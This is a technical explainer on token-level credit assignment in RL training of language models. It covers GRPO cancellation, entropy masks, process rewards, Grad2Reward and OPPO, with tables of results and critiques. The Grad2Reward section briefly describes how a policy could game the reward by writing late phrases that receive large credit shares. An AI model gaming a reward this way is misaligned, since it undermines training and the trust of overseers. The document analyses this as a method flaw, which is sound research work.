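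Suppose a correct response has an advantage of 1, a wrong one has −1, and each uses the word "so" once, with the model equally uncertain about it both times. Suppose also that the contexts are similar enough that ⟨h_j, h_k⟩ is 0.9 of ‖h_j‖². The push on "so" in the correct response is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 of what it would be without the wrong response. If the wrong response uses "so" twice, the push is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the word loses probability even though its response was correct. A word that appears only in the correct response keeps its full push. The cancellation hypothesis is that opposite signals cancel for tokens common to right and wrong responses, and tokens more specific to the right ones get stronger reinforcement.

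### Testing the cancellation hypothesis

Cheng and colleagues recorded the log-probability of every token before and after individual GRPO steps on mathematics problems. Correct and incorrect responses had almost the same proportions of tokens whose log-probability rose and fell, and the changes were similar in size. For nearly half of the tokens, the log-probability moved against the sign of the response's advantage, which they call token flipping. Most of the flipping disappeared when the loss included only correct responses.

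An even split doesn't show that the interactions are useful, because large random side effects would produce the same split. The count also includes any change in log-probability above one millionth, so some of these movements may be too small to matter.

A masking experiment tests the mechanism more directly. The researchers compared a given token's log-probability after two updates, one with the full batch and one with a chosen set of other tokens removed from the loss. Random sets had raised the log-probability in 50% of cases, while sets of tokens that were both identical to the given token and low in confidence had raised it in 75%. Sets that met only one of these two conditions gave 66% and 43%. The results were nearly the same whether the update changed the last matrix or all the weights.

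This is good evidence that the predicted interactions exist, but the test used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Language-model training normally uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradient of each weight. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries, which would have hidden the tokens' relative contributions. The size of the effect in ordinary training is therefore less certain. The last-matrix approximation is also rough for individual tokens, since updating that matrix alone moved a token in the same direction as a full update about 70% of the time.

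Cheng and colleagues tested whether the surviving signal favours useful tokens by estimating token values. They sampled 256 continuations from the prefix with the token and 256 from the prefix without it, and compared the success rates. They then divided the difference by one minus the token's probability, so that it compares the token with its alternatives. Tokens that GRPO had boosted had higher values than those it had suppressed, in both correct and incorrect responses. The average gap in success probability was small, in the thousandths, and grew with the batch size and the number of responses per prompt.

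Any working policy gradient should produce such a gap, however. By the policy gradient theorem, a small step changes the average reward by

ΔJ ≈ E[Σ_t A_t · Δlog π_θ(y_t | s_t)]

A step that raises the average reward must, on balance, raise the probabilities of tokens with higher advantages. The sampling experiment confirms that token-level credit reaches the update, but it can't show that cancellation between identical tokens is the reason.

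A comparison between GRPO and training on correct responses alone has a similar limit. Starting from the same weights and batch, training on correct responses alone mostly boosted template and formatting tokens, while GRPO put more of its boost on nouns, verbs and conjunctions. But when rewards are 0 or 1, training on correct responses alone is REINFORCE without a baseline, and for a single prompt its expected update has the same direction as GRPO's. The extra boosts to formatting are therefore sampling noise. More data would also remove this noise, but subtracting the group mean removes it sooner. Seen this way, cancellation is the usual variance reduction from a baseline, measured at individual tokens.

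The paper's variance argument wrongly assumes that the scores of two responses to the same prompt have a positive inner product on average. When both responses are sampled independently from the current policy, each score averages zero, so their inner product does too. The positive contributions from matching tokens cancel the negative contributions from non-matching tokens on average. In a finite group, though, the scores don't sum to exactly zero, and without a baseline the average reward multiplies that sum. Subtracting the group mean removes this chance contribution to the update.

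### Does better batching help?

Under this hypothesis, signals can cancel only if they are in the same update. Training software often splits a batch at random, which spreads the responses to one prompt over several updates. If four right and four wrong responses have advantages of 1 and −1, a minibatch might receive three right responses and one wrong one. Their advantages add up to 2, so the update makes whatever these responses have in common more likely.

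Cheng and colleagues tried keeping all responses to a prompt in one minibatch. They also tried collecting responses until right and wrong ones were both well represented. Each sampling round covered 128 prompts with eight responses each, followed by four updates. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Ordinary batching | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both changes |
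|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The ordinary run with the seven-billion-parameter model collapsed, so part of that model's large gain comes from more stable training. Balancing the rewards also discards some responses and changes which prompts affect training, much as DAPO's dynamic sampling does, and the ordinary runs didn't use dynamic sampling. Keeping prompts together is a cleaner test and easier to recommend. It raised the average score of all three models, though it slightly lowered each one's AIME 2025 score.

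In another run, putting right and wrong responses into separate minibatches substantially reduced performance. This shows that the contrast should happen within one update. The idea that most credit assignment comes from interactions between identical, uncertain tokens remains a hypothesis. The experiments cover mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1 and models of up to seven billion parameters.

### Training only on undecided tokens

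If confident tokens contribute so little, training could leave them out. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, do this with a mask based on entropy:

H_t = −Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t) · log π_θ(a | s_t)

A token keeps the shared advantage if its entropy H_t is in the top 20% of the batch; otherwise its advantage is set to zero. In over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, half of the positions had entropy below 0.01 and a fifth were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "suppose" and "since" tended to have high entropy, while word endings and pieces of mathematical expressions had low entropy.

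The experiments compared the mask with ordinary DAPO training, with the same settings and 16 attempts at each problem. The accuracies are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Response length, all tokens | Response length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
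| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

On AIME 2025, the largest model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. The 8B model did much worse when trained on only the other 80% of tokens than when trained on the 20% or on all of them. The exact cut-off made little difference for that model. For the two larger models, keeping 10% of tokens was slightly worse than keeping 20%, and keeping all of them was clearly worse.

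The mask removes far less than 80% of the gradient, because d − p is almost zero where the model is confident. That explains why leaving those tokens out does little harm, but it doesn't explain an improvement of 11 points. Wang and colleagues think the mask encourages exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher with a 20% mask than with the other settings. The responses also became 24% to 61% longer, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. Longer responses take more computation to generate, though the mask itself adds almost none.

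Entropy depends on the prefix and not on the sampled token, so irrelevant tokens that pass the mask still get updates that average zero. The bias comes from the tokens the mask drops. If a model is confident when it makes a decisive mistake, those tokens get no correction. Entropy is useful as a filter but measures importance poorly. A choice between "so" and "thus" can have high entropy and no effect on the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that the value gap between boosted and suppressed tokens was largest when they included about the top 40% of tokens by entropy, and smaller when they included only the most uncertain ones.

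### Rewarding steps instead of answers

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution. If r_k is the reward at position k, a token's return is the sum of the rewards from there on:

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

Subtracting a baseline from G_t gives an advantage that varies along the response. However, adding up step scores changes the objective. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9 each and gets another 1 for its answer, for a total of 3.7. A wrong solution with ten plausible steps at 0.8 each scores 8, so training would favour it over the correct one.

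Rewarding each step by the change in an estimated success probability avoids this, but has the same trade-off as generalised advantage estimation. If a step's advantage is a sum that includes all later changes and the final reward, the process model is only a baseline. Cutting the sum short gives each step its own credit, but errors in the estimates then bias the gradient.

Process reward models learn to score steps from labels for individual steps, so they are hard to extend to fields without clear right answers. Zhang's survey treats their scores, like those of critics and judges, as proxies unless someone has checked them against real continuations. Measuring credit causally would mean restoring the same state, running both the chosen action and an alternative, and comparing the rewards. VinePPO comes close to this by sampling continuations, but it has to generate much more text.

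*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also restarts from shared prefixes, but it trains on the continuations as well. It masks the prefix, so only the new tokens receive a gradient, and it divides the loss by the number of new tokens. If the prefix takes up 800 of 1,000 tokens, each of the other 200 gets five times the weight it would have if the loss were divided by the full length.

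Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, avoid step labels by using the gradients of a language model that judges the response. For a verdict z, the prompt x, a response y and a criterion c, they compute for each token's embedding e_t

b_t = e_t · ∇_{e_t} log p_judge(z | x, y, c)

A softmax turns these numbers into shares α_t that add up to 1, and each token's reward is α_t · R. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy, and each satisfied criterion takes one backward pass through it. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, compared with 65.9 for GRPO with a shared reward.

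The total reward stays the same, so padding a response brings no direct benefit. But the usual argument for dropping earlier rewards fails, because the shares depend on the whole response. Suppose a two-token response earns a total of 1 whether its last token is A or B. The tokens' shares are 0.5 and 0.5 if it ends in A, but 0.2 and 0.8 if it ends in B. The last token's return is then 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so training favours B without any gain in quality. A policy could learn to write late phrases that receive large shares. The shares are also only first-order estimates of the effect of setting every embedding to zero, which is a very large change to the judge's input.

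### Showing the model the answer

For problems with known answers, a model can compare what it wrote with what it would have written had it known the answer. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, score every sampled token twice, once with the correct answer y* in the prompt and once without it:

log λ_t = log π(y_t | x, y*, y_1 … y_{t−1}) − log π(y_t | s_t)

A positive value means that the answer makes the token more likely. OPPO starts from the group's success rate and adds each log λ_t to the log-odds of success. This is the Bayesian update that TPPO's critic learns, but without a critic. The change in estimated success probability is the token's raw advantage, which for small changes is

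A_t ≈ V_t(1 − V_t) · log λ_t

If V is 0.5 and the token is 1.5 times as likely when the model sees the answer, V rises by 0.1, to 0.6. If V is already 0.95, the same ratio raises it by only 0.016. Tokens therefore tend to get more credit when the outcome still seems uncertain. Scoring with the policy itself takes one additional forward pass per response. A variant uses a stronger model that doesn't change during training.

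However, OPPO divides by the token's ordinary probability, while the exact update divides by its probability in failed responses. Suppose a token raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75. It is then 1.5 times as likely in successful responses as overall, but three times as likely as in failed ones. OPPO therefore multiplies the odds of success by 1.5 instead of 3, which raises its estimate only to 0.6. The paper says that a perfect scorer would recover the exact recursion, but this error would remain even with a perfect scorer.

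A model given the answer may also favor text that hints at it, whether or not the reasoning is sound. OPPO therefore keeps only the size of the raw advantage from this comparison and takes the sign from the response's group-relative advantage, so the verifier determines the direction of the update. Without this step, the reward rose quickly at first but fell after about 150 updates, and accuracy on AIME 2024 ended at 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%.

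*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) also uses the verifier to set the direction of the update. It gives smaller weights to tokens with a high "counterfactual sensitivity" and rescales the weights to preserve the total credit.

Fixing the sign introduces other problems. If a correct response contains a mistake that the model later repairs, the mistake gets a positive advantage, and a worse mistake gets a larger one. OPPO's last step also subtracts the average over the group, which can turn a small positive advantage negative.

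Even the probabilities of tokens that don't matter can drift, because the size of the advantage depends on which token the model picked. For example, suppose two synonyms each have probability 0.5 at a point where 80% of continuations succeed, and the answer changes their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The raw advantages are then about 0.065 and 0.185 in size. If they are made positive after success and negative after failure, the average update to the first synonym's logit is −0.018, whereas a shared advantage would give an average update of zero.

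The measured gains are still sizeable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 40,000 mathematics problems with groups of eight responses:

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, shared advantage | 72.8% | 54.0% | 46.4% |
| OPPO, scored by the policy itself | 76.0% | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| OPPO, scored by Qwen3-32B | 77.4% | 60.0% | 51.3% |

The version scored by the policy itself is the fairer test of credit assignment, since a 32-billion-parameter scorer also transfers some of its knowledge to the policy. The paper's absolute numbers need some caution because its AIME 2024 results differ between tables. Another table, for a model labelled Qwen3-4B, gives single-attempt accuracies of 26.7% for GRPO and 31.7% for OPPO, although its MATH-500 results are close to those above. Both tables show a gain for OPPO on AIME, but the size of that gain needs an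 independent check.

### At most one bit per response

One argument suggests that a shared reward can't teach very much. If a response passes with probability p, its pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that the maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 0.5. At a pass rate of one in eight it is 0.54 bits, and at 1% it is only 0.08.

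Supervised training provides much more information per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage in its weights for every token of training text, and takes this to suggest that pre-training delivers information at roughly that rate. A pass-or-fail reward for a 10,000-token response supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token.

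The limit does apply to what training can learn *about the reward*. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 responses each receives at most about a million bits, or 128 kilobytes. That is too little to teach the model a large body of unfamiliar facts, whatever the baseline or clipping rule. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a small test on a personal blog, reports 60 training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number. Supervised learning was far more efficient than reinforcement learning. This task is the worst case for reinforcement learning, because the model can't guess a random number from anything it already knows.

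A small amount of information can still change behaviour a great deal. If a model has 1,000 ways of approaching a problem and only one works, identifying it takes about 10 bits. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights for updates from a megabit or gigabit of data. A low limit on information is thus a reason to expect small adapters to be enough, but it doesn't limit how much accuracy can improve. The update multiplies each response's result by a score that has an entry for every trained weight and comes from the model itself.

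*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative essay, argues that the few bits have a large effect because they concern the task itself, whereas most next-token predictions don't. It adds that reinforcement learning still needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, which is consistent with rewards carrying little information at low pass rates. Its comparison with supervised training on the model's own successful responses is less convincing. The model wrote every token in those responses, so the only new information is that they passed, yet the essay treats them as a dense source of information. Since both methods get the same number of bits, any advantage of reinforcement learning has to come from baselines, wrong answers or fresh samples.

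Finding one decisive token among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. Under the bound of one bit per reward, even an ideal learner with no other clues would need at least 14 responses to find it. Group averages and entropy masks can't lower that minimum, because they add no information about the reward and can only reduce noise. Other sources do add information: sampled continuations provide more rewards, process labels provide judgements of individual steps, and a correct answer between 0 and 999 carries up to 10 bits.
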